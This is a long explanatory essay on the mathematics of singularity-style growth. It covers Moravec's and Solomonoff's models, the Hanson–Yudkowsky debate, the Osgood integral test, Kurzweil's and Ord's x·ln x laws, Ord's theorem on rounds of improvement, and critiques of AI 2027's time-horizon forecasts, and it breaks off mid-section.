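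Moravec doubted his starting assumption that computing speed grows exponentially with knowledge, V = exp(W). The rule fits independent inventions whose benefits multiply. For example, a better sorting algorithm halves the work, a simpler processor design doubles what the same circuits can do, and a new kind of circuit fits twice as many into the same space. But a lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge itself takes computation. So he tried weaker rules. Making speed grow with the exponential of the square root of W still produced a singularity, but making speed proportional to knowledge, V = W, produced only exponential growth.

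He was surprised that a small change in assumptions brought the infinity back. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, W, then total computing power is V = W². With people still contributing, the solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2.

### The 1998 exchange

Moravec's note came a few months after an argument on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quoted the halving-times passage from Yudkowsky's essay and called it "the closest I've seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth". He then asked what the growth rate in that argument was supposed to depend on.

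The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shrunk to a third, and for most of history humanity had grown while computers did not improve at all. This counts against the idea that the rate of hardware progress depends on the thinking power of all humanity, computers included. The rate might instead depend only on the thinking power devoted to hardware research. That had also grown a great deal in half a century without a matching fall in the doubling time, though Hanson asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time, or that a large group of computer researchers in 1700 would have made much progress.

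These objections weaken Solomonoff's model more than Yudkowsky's, because all of Hanson's examples concern the number of researchers. Two people may get in each other's way or discover the same thing twice, whereas one person working at double speed does two years of work in a year by definition. But the history Hanson cited also raises a difficulty for Yudkowsky's model. If far more research effort produced the same steady doubling, each doubling may have required more work than the last, so two years of work may not always be enough for one.

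Damien Sullivan (1998), another member of the list, disputed the premise that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced Moore's Law. Engineers use each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. He doubted that anyone could have built the chips of 1998 without their predecessors, certainly not in two years. Computers were therefore already helping to improve computers, and this had produced exponential growth. Sullivan saw no reason why growth should become explosive once computers supplied the ideas as well.

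Research tools became millions of times more powerful without shortening the doubling time, and there are two possible explanations. The tools may have contributed little to the pace, in which case putting computers in charge of the research would be a real change. Or they may have contributed a lot, but harder problems offset the gain. In that case, much of the gain from faster researchers might disappear in the same way.

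Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he had meant the passage as an "illustration of explosive growth and positive feedback, not a technical argument". He granted that the scenario was implausible as it stood, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AI systems would have exactly human abilities and the human doubling time. He still called it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed. He regarded it as a "least-case argument" for what would happen once technology could speed up the minds developing it.

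Hanson replied that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other respects, so anyone who wanted to use it as a lower bound on future growth would have to defend it. Yudkowsky referred him to two longer web pages. Hanson had the stronger argument, because a scenario used as a lower bound, unlike one used only as an illustration, must include everything that would slow the process down.

### Using computers and running on them

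Ten years later, in a blog debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky returned to the question of whether Moore's Law already feeds on itself. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed testing this by changing the level of computing power and seeing how much the rate of progress responds. In his analogy, someone who buys one bond and spends the interest has a slightly higher income for good, but no compound growth. Compound growth requires extra wealth, whatever its source, to keep producing more wealth.

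For Intel, the question is how much slower work on the next generation of chips would be if the engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much faster if they had sealed machines from 2018. Yudkowsky guessed that a doubling would take 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones, instead of the usual 18. At 18 months per doubling, computers from 1998 were about a hundred times weaker than those from 2008, so he was guessing that a hundredfold change in computing power changes the speed of progress by about 5%. He had never worked at Intel and said he couldn't really answer the question.

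One commenter thought the guess was plainly wrong, since nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and spend somewhat more on computing, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. They were all outsiders, and nobody had data. Settling the dispute would require measuring how much of a chip engineer's progress depends on computing power and how much on everything else.

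The contrasting case is a world where the engineers run on their own chips. Imagine that they are uploads, meaning human minds copied into software, and that the rest of the economy lives in the same computers. Give them chips from six doublings ahead, and research goes 64 times as fast by an outside clock. With *y* for the subjective time that has passed and *s* for computing speed, Moore's Law becomes s = exp(y). Subjective time itself runs at speed *s*, so

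dy/dt = exp(y)

which has the solution y = −ln(C − t) and becomes infinite at the date *C*. (This is Moravec's computers-only equation again, with subjective time in the place of knowledge.)

We can't determine from past data whether this is the right way to extend Moore's Law. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so progress that was exponential in calendar years was also exponential in years of human work. Yudkowsky preferred to measure it in years of work because progress comes from researchers rather than the passage of time. His reasoning seems right but incomplete, because progress also depends on factories, experiments and investors, and a faster mind does not speed them up.

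He avoided this difficulty by assuming that robots, sensors and factories all keep up with the chips, though he said several times that it would never happen like this. In the comments, Hanson called the model "extremely stark" because it left out what even simple models of economic growth include. He added that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating.

The scenario is more robust against temporary obstacles. Suppose that chip technology stalls and researchers need ten years of work to find a way forward. If they are running 64 times as fast as people by then, the delay lasts eight weeks in outside time. A permanent ceiling on computing speed, however, would prevent a singularity, because the researchers' subjective time would then pass at a very fast but constant rate.

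### The view from inside

For the researchers themselves, each doubling still takes two years, and by their own records Moore's Law would be continuing on schedule. Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one only when measured by a clock outside the computer.

Hutter examines this difference for a virtual world whose inhabitants are software. If extra computing power speeds up the whole world uniformly, including the inhabitants' minds, they can't notice the change from inside. If they can see out, the outside world appears to slow down. When the speed-up is hyperbolic, they experience an endless subjective future within a finite period of outside time, and the outside world appears to them to stop. Hutter compares this to a black hole with the roles reversed. An astronaut falling in reaches the singularity in finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer never sees them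 cross the edge.

Human observers would see more happening but understand less of it. For a while they could record events in the virtual world and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Eventually their instruments would be too slow, and whatever they could still measure might look like noise, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. Hutter concludes that outsiders could not recognize an intelligence explosion and insiders would not experience one.

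A speed explosion is therefore not automatically an explosion of anything else, since people who have the same thoughts a thousand times faster are no cleverer than before. They would still have an enormous effect on everyone outside, who would receive a thousand years of research in a year. But the speed-up has to be nearly uniform. Hutter notes that if a mind speeds up and its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each observation but receives less information for every hour of thought. A chip designer in that position would spend most of their subjective life waiting for test results.

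### What the four years depend on

The halving-times argument is arithmetically sound. An infinite speed after 4 years, or after 2.9 with continuous upgrading, requires all of the following:

- Software exists that can do every part of the research at human level.
- Research output is proportional to computing speed. In Solomonoff's version it must be proportional to the number of researchers, which is a stronger demand.
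- Better chips make individual minds faster. With clock speeds flat, the gain has to come from parallel processing. Yudkowsky assumed that brains are parallel enough for this to work, at least until every part of the simulated brain is already running at once.
- Every doubling takes the same two years of work, whether it is the first or the fiftieth.
- Nothing in the loop keeps to calendar time. If one month of each round went into building a factory at ordinary speed, no doubling could ever take less than a month, and growth would be exponential again.
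- Computing speed has no upper limit.

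## How strongly progress must feed on itself to reach infinity

Progress grows only exponentially if its speed is proportional to *x*, but reaches infinity if its speed is proportional to x², so there must be a boundary somewhere in between. In 1999, Moravec could not find it because the intermediate cases were hard to solve. He guessed that growth just short of the boundary would be "non-computably rapid", meaning faster than any computer program could work out. By October 2003, he had found that among powers of *x*, the boundary is at *x* itself, and any higher power leads to infinity.

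### Solving the power law

The simplest way to vary the strength of the feedback is to raise *x* to a power:

dx/dt = k·x^p

The power *p* is the growth exponent. Doubling *x* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p, which is about 1.4 for *p* = 1/2, 2 for *p* = 1 and 4 for *p* = 2. The growth rate is k·x^(p−1), which falls as *x* rises if *p* is below 1 and rises with *x* if *p* is above 1.

To solve the equation, let z = x^(1−p). The rate of change of *z* is (1 − p)·x^(−p)·dx/dt, and when k·x^p replaces dx/dt, the powers of *x* cancel:

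dz/dt = (1 − p)·k

So *z* changes at a constant speed, and

x^(1−p) = x0^(1−p) + (1 − p)·k·t

(For *p* = 1, *z* is always 1 and tells us nothing, but the solution is the usual exponential.)

If *p* is below 1, the right side increases linearly forever. In the long run, *x* grows like t^(1/(1−p)), which is *t* for *p* = 0, t² for *p* = 1/2 and t^10 for *p* = 0.9. These curves have no upper limit, but every growing exponential eventually overtakes them.

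If *p* is above 1, the left side is 1/x^(p−1) and the right side falls in a straight line. When it reaches zero, *x* is infinite. This happens at

T = 1/((p − 1)·k·x0^(p−1))

In terms of the time left, T − t, the solution is

x(t) = 1/[(p − 1)·k·(T − t)]^(1/(p−1))

Growth is therefore hyperbolic for every exponent *p* above 1. *x* is inversely proportional to the time left before it reaches infinity when *p* = 2, to the square of that time when *p* = 1.5, and to its tenth power when *p* = 1.1.

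The formula for *T* contains k·x0^(p−1), which is the initial growth rate of *x*. If we call this rate *r*, the time *x* takes to reach infinity is 1/((p − 1)r). When *r* is 0.35 per year, the usual rate for Moore's Law, this time is about 2.9/(p − 1) years.

| Growth exponent *p* | Long-run shape | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
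| 0.5 | t² | 1.41 | 177 | never |
| 0.9 | t^10 | 1.07 | 29 | never |
| 1 | exponential | 1 | 20 | never |
| 1.1 | 1/(T − t)^10 | 0.93 | 14 | 29 |
| 1.5 | 1/(T − t)² | 0.71 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 1/(T − t) | 0.5 | 2.88 | 2.89 |

The third column shows why every exponent above 1 leads to infinity. In Yudkowsky's argument, each doubling took half as long as the last, but any fixed fraction below 1 gives the same result. If each doubling took 99% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would still take only 100 times as long as the first.

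The exponent also determines how suddenly *x* becomes infinite. For *p* = 2, *x* reaches a thousand times its starting value only about a day before it becomes infinite, while for *p* = 1.1 it reaches that value with half the time still to go.

### The receding singularity

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n. With *x* starting at 1 and *k* set to 1, the equation and its solution are

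dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n

and *x* becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. For *n* = 1 the exponent is 2 and infinity comes at *t* = 1. For *n* = 10 the exponent is 1.1 and infinity comes at *t* = 10. For *n* = 1,000 the exponent is 1.001, and for chips that start out doubling every two years, infinity is about 2,900 years away.

As *n* grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the solution approaches e^t, since the limit of (n/(n − t))^n is a standard definition of the exponential function. Exponential growth is therefore the limiting case, in which the singularity is infinitely far in the future. For any exponent above 1, Moravec writes, "there is a singularity, just far away".

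This makes it very hard to measure the exponent precisely enough to determine whether *x* will become infinite. Starting from a two-year doubling time, *x* grows 32-fold in ten years if *p* is exactly 1 and 34-fold if *p* is 1.01. Only the second curve becomes infinite, after 288 years. No record of computing progress is precise enough to distinguish the two curves.

The economist Robert Solow had made a similar calculation for a whole economy. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, supposed that a country invests a tenth of its output and that output rises as the 1.05th power of its capital, meaning its stock of machines, buildings and perhaps knowledge. Increasing capital by 20% would then increase output by 21%, an advantage so slight that it might be undetectable. If capital and output start out about equal, output becomes infinite in 1/(0.05 × 0.1) = 200 years. (With three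 times as much capital as output, it would take 600.)

Solow criticized a group of growth theories that needed an exponent of exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly lower, growth dies away, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time. He also dismissed the reply that this might take a million years. In his example, that would require an exponent of about 1.00001, which nobody could distinguish from 1.

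### A test for any growth law

Nothing requires progress to follow a power law. More generally, the speed of progress could be any positive function of the present level:

dx/dt = f(x)

Whether *x* becomes infinite depends on how long the climb takes. At level *x*, gaining a small amount dx takes a time of dx/f(x), just as covering a short distance takes the distance divided by the speed. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

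T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x0 to infinity

If this integral is finite, *x* becomes infinite at time *T*; otherwise *x* is finite at every date. Mathematicians call this the Osgood condition. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states it as necessary and sufficient, provided that *f* is positive at every level from x0 upwards and free of certain irregularities. If *f* fell to zero at some level, *x* would never get past that level.

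Progress can reach infinity in finite time only if the later stages of growth pass quickly enough for their durations to add up to a finite total. If x grows at the rate f(x) = x², going from 1,000 to infinity takes a thousandth as long as going from 1 to infinity. If f(x) = x, every doubling takes the same time, so x never reaches infinity.

Growth from one finite level to another takes a finite time, so whether *x* reaches infinity in a finite time depends only on how *f* behaves at arbitrarily high levels. If progress is exactly exponential until computers are a trillion times faster than today, and its rate is proportional to *x*² from then on, the result is a singularity. If the order is reversed, *x* grows hyperbolically until it has increased a trillionfold, then exponentially, and never becomes infinite.

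Even if output per unit of capital rises with the amount of capital, capital may not become infinite in finite time, because the rise may be too slow. Solow wrote in his main text that it would, but in a footnote to the same article he gave the integral test and acknowledged that some functions that curve upwards fail it.

Random disturbances do not change the result. Foondun and Nualart (2019), in *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations*, discuss a quantity *x* that grows at speed *f*(*x*) while Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter, pushes it up and down. If *f* is never negative and never decreases as *x* rises, *x* becomes infinite under the same condition as before. If the integral is infinite, *x* stays finite, because the jitter can add only a finite amount in any finite period, which has no more effect than a higher starting level. If the integral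 is finite, the jitter will eventually lift *x* to a level from which it reaches infinity in very little time.

### Between exponential and infinite growth

For powers of *x*, the integral is infinite if the exponent is 1 or less and finite if it is greater than 1. But some functions, the simplest being *x*·ln *x*, grow faster than *x* and more slowly than every power with an exponent above 1.

Moravec used 1 + ln x instead of ln x, so that the factor equals 1 at the start rather than zero. Call this factor *L*. Since *L* is the logarithm of *x* plus a constant, its rate of change is the growth rate of *x*. If dx/dt = x·L, the growth rate is *L*, and therefore

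dL/dt = L

The logarithm grows exponentially, so *x* follows a double exponential, x = exp(e^t − 1), and stays finite. If dx/dt = x·L², then dL/dt = L². The logarithm then grows hyperbolically, and both it and *x* become infinite at *t* = 1.

In general, multiplying *x* by a power of *L* makes the logarithm follow the power law that *x* followed before, with the boundary again at 1. The singularity recedes in the same way, coming at *t* = *n* when the power of *L* is (n + 1)/n.

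Progress reaches a singularity only if its doubling time shrinks fast enough for the sum of all the doubling times to be finite. After *n* doublings from a starting value of 1, ln x is proportional to *n*. With f(x) = x·ln x, the relative growth rate is also proportional to *n*, so successive doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit because the third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. With f(x) = x·(ln x)², the times are roughly proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the sum of these numbers never exceeds 1.65, so x reaches infinity in a finite time.

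The table compares some of these laws. In each, *x* starts at 1 with a growth rate of 1, so if the initial doubling time is two years, one unit of time is 2.9 years.

| Speed of progress dx/dt | Solution x(t) | *x* at *t* = 0.99 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|
| x·√L | exp(t + t²/4) | 3.4 | never |
| x·L | exp(e^t − 1) | 5.4 | never |
| x·L·(1 + ln L) | exp(exp(e^t − 1) − 1) | 84 | never |
| x·L^1.1 | exp((10/(10 − t))^10 − 1) | 6.3 | *t* = 10 |
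| x·L² | exp(t/(1 − t)) | 10^43 | *t* = 1 |
| x² | 1/(1 − t) | 100 | *t* = 1 |
| exp(x − 1) | 1 − ln(1 − t) | 5.6 | *t* = 1 |

The last three laws all reach infinity at *t* = 1. At high levels, x·L² is the weakest feedback of the three and exp(x − 1) the strongest, yet just before *t* = 1 the weakest feedback has produced by far the highest value. With weaker feedback, *x* takes longer to go from high values to infinity, so it has to reach those values earlier to finish at the same time. With the exponential law, *x* is still below 6 when only a hundredth of the time is left. The x·L² and exp(x − 1) curves are singular but not hyperbolic.

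The third row multiplies x·L by another logarithmic factor, 1 + ln L. This gives a triple exponential, which is still finite at every date, and Moravec found that each further nested logarithm adds another level of exponentials. At any stage, raising the last factor to a power above 1 produces a singularity again. These laws lie closer and closer to the boundary between finite growth and a singularity, and all of them are computable, although Moravec had guessed in 1999 that they would not be.

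He wondered what would happen if the product contained infinitely many nested factors, and imagined a function "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity". No such function exists, because the infinite product is infinite for every *x* above 1. The factors approach 1 too slowly for it to converge, with the *n*th factor about 1 + 2/*n* for large *n*.

In practice, whether a law leads to infinity has little to do with how fast it is. A power law with an exponent of 1.1 becomes infinite at *t* = 10 and the double exponential in the second row never does, yet the double exponential is far larger for almost the whole period. It reaches about 10^9,565 at *t* = 10, and the power law passes it only in the last instant. Any physical limit would have stopped both long before that.

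### Kurzweil's case for one logarithm

In 2003, Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge discussed which of these laws was realistic, in an exchange published as *Singularity Math Trialogue*. Kurzweil, whom Sandberg quotes, found it hard to justify in theory that knowledge grows at a rate that depends on a power of knowledge above 1. He thought he could justify a rate that is the product of two components, one proportional to *x* and the other to its logarithm.

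Kurzweil's example was the internet. He judged that its value to him rose only with the logarithm of the number of users, *n*. Multiplying that by the *n* people who use it makes the total value proportional to n·log n. He contrasted this with Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value is proportional to n².

If the speed of progress is proportional to the value of the network, Metcalfe's rule gives a singularity, while Kurzweil's gives a double exponential, which stays finite at any given time. The choice between the rules depends on one user's impression of how much he gains from a bigger network. Both results also assume that a network's value to its users translates directly into faster growth.

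Kurzweil's argument has another weakness. He allowed that "some (or one)" of the components might be logarithmic. One logarithm gives double-exponential growth, but two give a rate of progress of x·(ln x)², which Moravec's equations show reaches infinity in a finite time. To rule out a singularity, one would therefore have to exclude a second logarithm as well as powers of *x* above 1. A second logarithm could arise, for instance, if larger networks made each conversation more useful as well as making more conversations possible.

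The data available at the time could not settle the question. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil suggested that the data might be enough to justify a double exponential, but he ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed unlikely. Even a perfect fit to a double exponential would not have identified the cause. Kurzweil's earlier model, in which spending rises on a fixed schedule, can produce exactly the same curve as x·ln x feedback, so we can't tell from *x* alone whether growth was driven from outside or by feedback.

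### What the choice of formula decides

The philosopher Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, arrived at the x·ln x law independently and later found that Kurzweil had proposed it for the same reason. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026), he imagines a population of *x* AI researchers who benefit slightly from each other's work, so each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of the population.

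His main warning is about the power law, a form that most recent models of AI improving AI take from economics. The exponent summarizes how research builds on earlier research and how much harder new ideas are to find. In these equations, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. A modeler who fits a power law to faster-than-exponential progress will therefore always predict a singularity because of the choice of formula, whatever the data.

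Ord gives the example of a measure of AI capability, *x*, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, *x* follows exp(0.05t²), with *t* in months, and never becomes infinite. The growth rate at every moment equals the square root of 0.2·ln *x*, so feedback from capability to its own growth rate can produce the same curve as a growth rate that depends only on time.

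In the same numbers, the growth rate triples between the first month and the third while *x* rises by about half. A power law fitted to them has an exponent of 3.7 and reaches infinity about five weeks later. On Ord's curve, *x* would by then be only 2.4 times its starting level.

Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit over time, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. They take the terms from a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. But the simplest model associated with that paper does not allow a Type I explosion. As World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* summarizes it, a single parameter describes the returns to accumulated capability, and increasing returns lead to infinity in finite time.

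Models with several interacting quantities can be harder to classify, because they don't always reduce to a single f(x). Trammell found an error in one of the 2019 paper's proofs and supplied a correct one. Charles Jones suspected there was a neater argument, and in December 2025 he got one from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. He published it as a condition for finite-time blow-up in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026).

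One could object that the zone between exponential growth and infinity is too thin to matter. If progress follows x·ln x but research also gets slightly harder, so that the speed of progress is proportional to x^0.99·ln x, growth is slower than exponential in the long run. Ord accepts that such effects could easily push a process out of the zone. But he argues that the zone looks vanishingly thin only if one assumes a power law and picks the exponent at random, and that it becomes much wider when improvement comes in separate rounds.

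The objection is even weaker over any realistic range. With x^0.99·ln x, the growth rate rises until *x* reaches about 10^43, and then falls. For any practical purpose in chipmaking, this is super-exponential growth without a singularity, however it is classified as *x* goes to infinity.

Measuring the exponent would not settle the question either. The local exponent at any level of *x* is the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when *x* rises by 1%. For x·L, it is 1.13 when *x* has grown a thousandfold and 1.07 when it has grown a millionfold. For x·L², it is 1.25 and 1.13 at the same points. Both exponents stay above 1 and fall towards 1, but only the second law leads to infinity. Forethought's paper concludes that without strong assumptions about the formula, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a coming singularity. It still counts a measured exponent above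 1 as limited evidence for one, and recommends tracking how the exponent changes.

The choice of *x* matters less here than for other questions about growth. Taking the logarithm of *x* can turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth, as it does for a double exponential, but it doesn't remove a singularity, because the logarithm becomes infinite when *x* does.

The infinity disappears when progress is measured on a scale with a maximum. Ord gives the example of a machine's average time between failures. If this became infinite on some date, the machine's reliability would merely have reached 100%, and the machine might still not be able to do anything new.

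## How quickly each round of improvement must shorten

In an equation such as dx/dt = k·x², every gain in *x* speeds up progress immediately. Chips and AI systems instead improve in rounds, because someone has to finish each better version before it can help with the next one. The time that the *n*th round takes is its generation time, T_n, a term Ord borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

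A continuous equation describes growth in rounds well enough when the rounds are short. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker thirty meters away, for example, builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to return to the microphone. Rounds of chip or AI development, however, can take months or years, and each one adds only a finite amount to *x*. For *x* to become infinite at some date, infinitely many rounds must finish before then, so their durations must add up to a finite total.

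### Adding up the rounds

Suppose that each round doubles *x* and that the rounds shorten as an inverse polynomial:

T_n = T_1/n^q

If the first round takes one unit of time, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on when *q* = 1, and 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on when *q* = 2.

The total time for *q* = 1 grows without limit, as it did for feedback of the form x·ln x. For *q* above 1, the total is finite, which can be shown by grouping the rounds into blocks: the first round alone, then rounds 2 and 3, rounds 4 to 7, rounds 8 to 15 and so on. The *k*th block after the first has 2^k rounds and takes at most 2^(k(1−q)) times as long as the first round. These bounds shrink by a constant factor from block to block, so their sum is finite.

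In an inverse exponential schedule, each round takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time of the last:

T_n = T_1·r^(n−1)

The total time is T_1/(1 − r), which is finite for every r below 1. If each round takes half as long as the last, the total is 2·T_1, or four years when the first round takes two years, as in the halving-times argument. If each round is 10% shorter than the last, the total is 10·T_1.

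| Length of the *n*th round | First 10 rounds | First 1,000 rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T_1/n | 2.9 | 7.5 | infinite |
| T_1/n^1.1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| T_1/n² | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 10% shorter each time | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| half as long each time | 2.00 | 2 | 2 |

(All durations are multiples of the first round.)

Early rounds are a poor guide to the total time. The 1/*n* schedule completes its first ten rounds more than twice as fast as the 10% schedule, but it has completed only about 12,000 rounds by the time the 10% schedule has completed infinitely many. The totals differ because the later rounds of the 10% schedule become so much shorter, and no one can tell from a finite record of rounds how the later ones will behave.

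### A forecast with doublings 10% shorter

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used such a schedule to estimate when AI would be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. The forecast supported AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. One of its methods extrapolates the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a system can complete at a given success rate. The extrapolation started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, which was doubling every 4.5 months in March 2025.

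The two forecasters gave a probability of 40% to 45% to a schedule in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and most of the rest to an ordinary exponential. One reason was that the doubling time had been about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with 7 months over the whole period from 2019, though few data points supported the recent figure. They also thought that later doublings might require less progress, because going from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier than going from one day to two days. Neither reason involves AI speeding up its own development, which they modeled separately.

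In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) added up the series and found that the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, around the end of 2028. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user reran the simulation, which mixes several growth curves, with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median forecast moved only to 2035. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the about 36 doublings from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take 44 of the 45 months, leaving one month for the horizon to grow from 15 minutes to infinity.

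The odd result comes from counting doublings from the start of the simulation. If the doubling time depended on the horizon instead, and was 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, the same rule would make it about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds. The horizon would then take more than 160 years to reach infinity. So the experiment shows that the forecasters' rule can't apply from an arbitrary starting point, but not that it must be wrong near 15 minutes. titotal's other main objection, that the forecasters had little evidence for this particular curve, is harder to answer. He also doubted that longer tasks get relatively easier for AI systems, since there are fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

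Forecasts from such models depend heavily on how quickly doublings shorten. METR, the research group that introduced the time-horizon measure, examined the 33-parameter successor to the AI 2027 forecast in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing only the parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling gets could move that model's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

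Whether a time horizon could become infinite is debatable. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argued that even a godlike AI would be a finite system with a finite horizon. Ord thinks an infinite horizon is at least conceivable because, like an infinite time between failures, it would only mean perfect reliability on certain tasks. But he points out that the horizon measures duration, not speed. An AI that can work on a task for a year without failing won't necessarily finish building the next AI any sooner.

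### Dates, rounds and capability

Whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time depends on both how fast the doubling time shrinks and which variable it shrinks with. In the table, *x* starts at 1 and doubles each round, and the length of each round is fixed when it begins.

| Doubling time falls with | Inverse polynomial | Inverse exponential |
|---|---|---|
| the calendar date | super-exponential, never infinite | double exponential, never infinite |
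| the number of rounds | infinite only if the power is above 1; after 1.64·T_1 for 1/n² | always infinite; after 2·T_1 if each round is half as long as the last |
| capability | infinite for any power above 0; after 2·T_1 for 1/x | always infinite; after 1.63·T_1 if the time halves whenever *x* rises by 1 |

A doubling time that falls with the date is still above zero at every date, so only finitely many doublings fit before it. Converting dates into rounds shows how far such schedules fall short of infinity. If the doubling time falls as 1/t^m, where *t* is the date, the number of doublings grows as t^(m+1). In terms of the number of rounds, the doubling time therefore falls as 1/n^q with

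q = m/(m + 1)

This is 1/2 for *m* = 1 and 2/3 for *m* = 2, and it approaches 1 as *m* rises but never reaches it. If the doubling time instead halves every decade, *q* is exactly 1 in the long run. That is Kurzweil's kind of growth, and it is the boundary case, in which the rounds keep shortening but their total duration is still infinite.

Converting capability into rounds has the opposite effect. Because each round doubles *x*, its value at the start of the *n*th round is 2^(n−1). If the length of a round is inversely proportional to capability, then

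T_n = T_1/x = T_1/2^(n−1)

which is the inverse exponential schedule with *r* = 1/2. More generally, a round length of T_1/x^s makes each round 2^(−s) times as long as the last. Rounds that shorten by 10% correspond to *s* = 0.15, or a growth exponent of about 1.15 in the power law dx/dt = k·x^p. Even a weak dependence on capability is enough for infinity because capability itself rises exponentially with the number of rounds.

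The conversion fails if rounds do not multiply *x*. Suppose each round adds 1, so that *x* goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If the length of a round is inversely proportional to capability, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their total length is infinite, and *x* grows only exponentially. If the length is inversely proportional to the square of capability, the total is finite. Moravec found the same difference between computing power proportional to knowledge and computing power proportional to the square of knowledge. A claim that better AI "halves the time to the next version" is therefore incomplete without a figure for how much better the next version is.

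### Ord's theorem

The two requirements, on time and on gains, can be separated completely. Ord proved this in his August 2026 paper for Forethought. Let G_n be the gain in *x* from the *n*th round, and suppose that every gain is finite and every round takes some time. Then *x* becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the durations T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... add up to a finite total, and
- the gains G_1 + G_2 + G_3 + ... add up without bound.

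Ord calls these the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the boundlessness condition.

Both conditions are necessary. If the durations have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so *x* is still finite on that date. If the gains never add up to more than some limit, *x* never exceeds its starting value plus that limit, however many rounds finish.

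Finally, suppose both conditions hold, and let *S* be the total duration. Since the gains add up without bound, *x* passes any given level after a finite number of rounds, and those rounds finish before *S*. Therefore *x* exceeds every level by time *S*.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the rounds shorten as 1/*n* and each multiplies *x* by 2^x. Starting from 1, *x* grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in 2.1 times the length of the first round, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, the rounds shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to *x*, yet *x* becomes infinite after about 100 times the length of the first round. If the first round takes two years, *x* becomes infinite after about two centuries, and its total gain reaches 1,000 only about three days before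 that.

These examples are deliberately extreme, and they show that the theorem is a limited guide to practice. Nobody living through them would consider the second process more explosive until its final days. The theorem gives the condition for growth to become infinite in finite time, but a process that fails to meet it can still exceed anything physically possible within a few rounds.

### Why bigger gains cannot replace shorter rounds

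Suppose every round takes at least some minimum time, T_min, perhaps because a factory or an experiment needs that long. By time *t*, at most t/T_min rounds have finished, so *x* is still finite, however much each round adds.

If every round lasts a year and adds x² to *x*, a starting value of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the first five years, and to about 10^208 after ten. From the same start, the continuous equation dx/dt = x² reaches infinity after one year. The only difference is how often the gains compound. This matters little with ordinary interest. At 100% a year, a dollar becomes $2 with yearly compounding, $2.71 with daily compounding and $2.72 with continuous compounding. But when the percentage growth rate rises with *x*, continuous compounding can give infinity where any fixed interval gives a finite number.

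The doubling time can hide this difference. To find it for a single round, divide the length of the round by the number of doublings it contains:

D_n = T_n/log2(x_n/x_(n−1))

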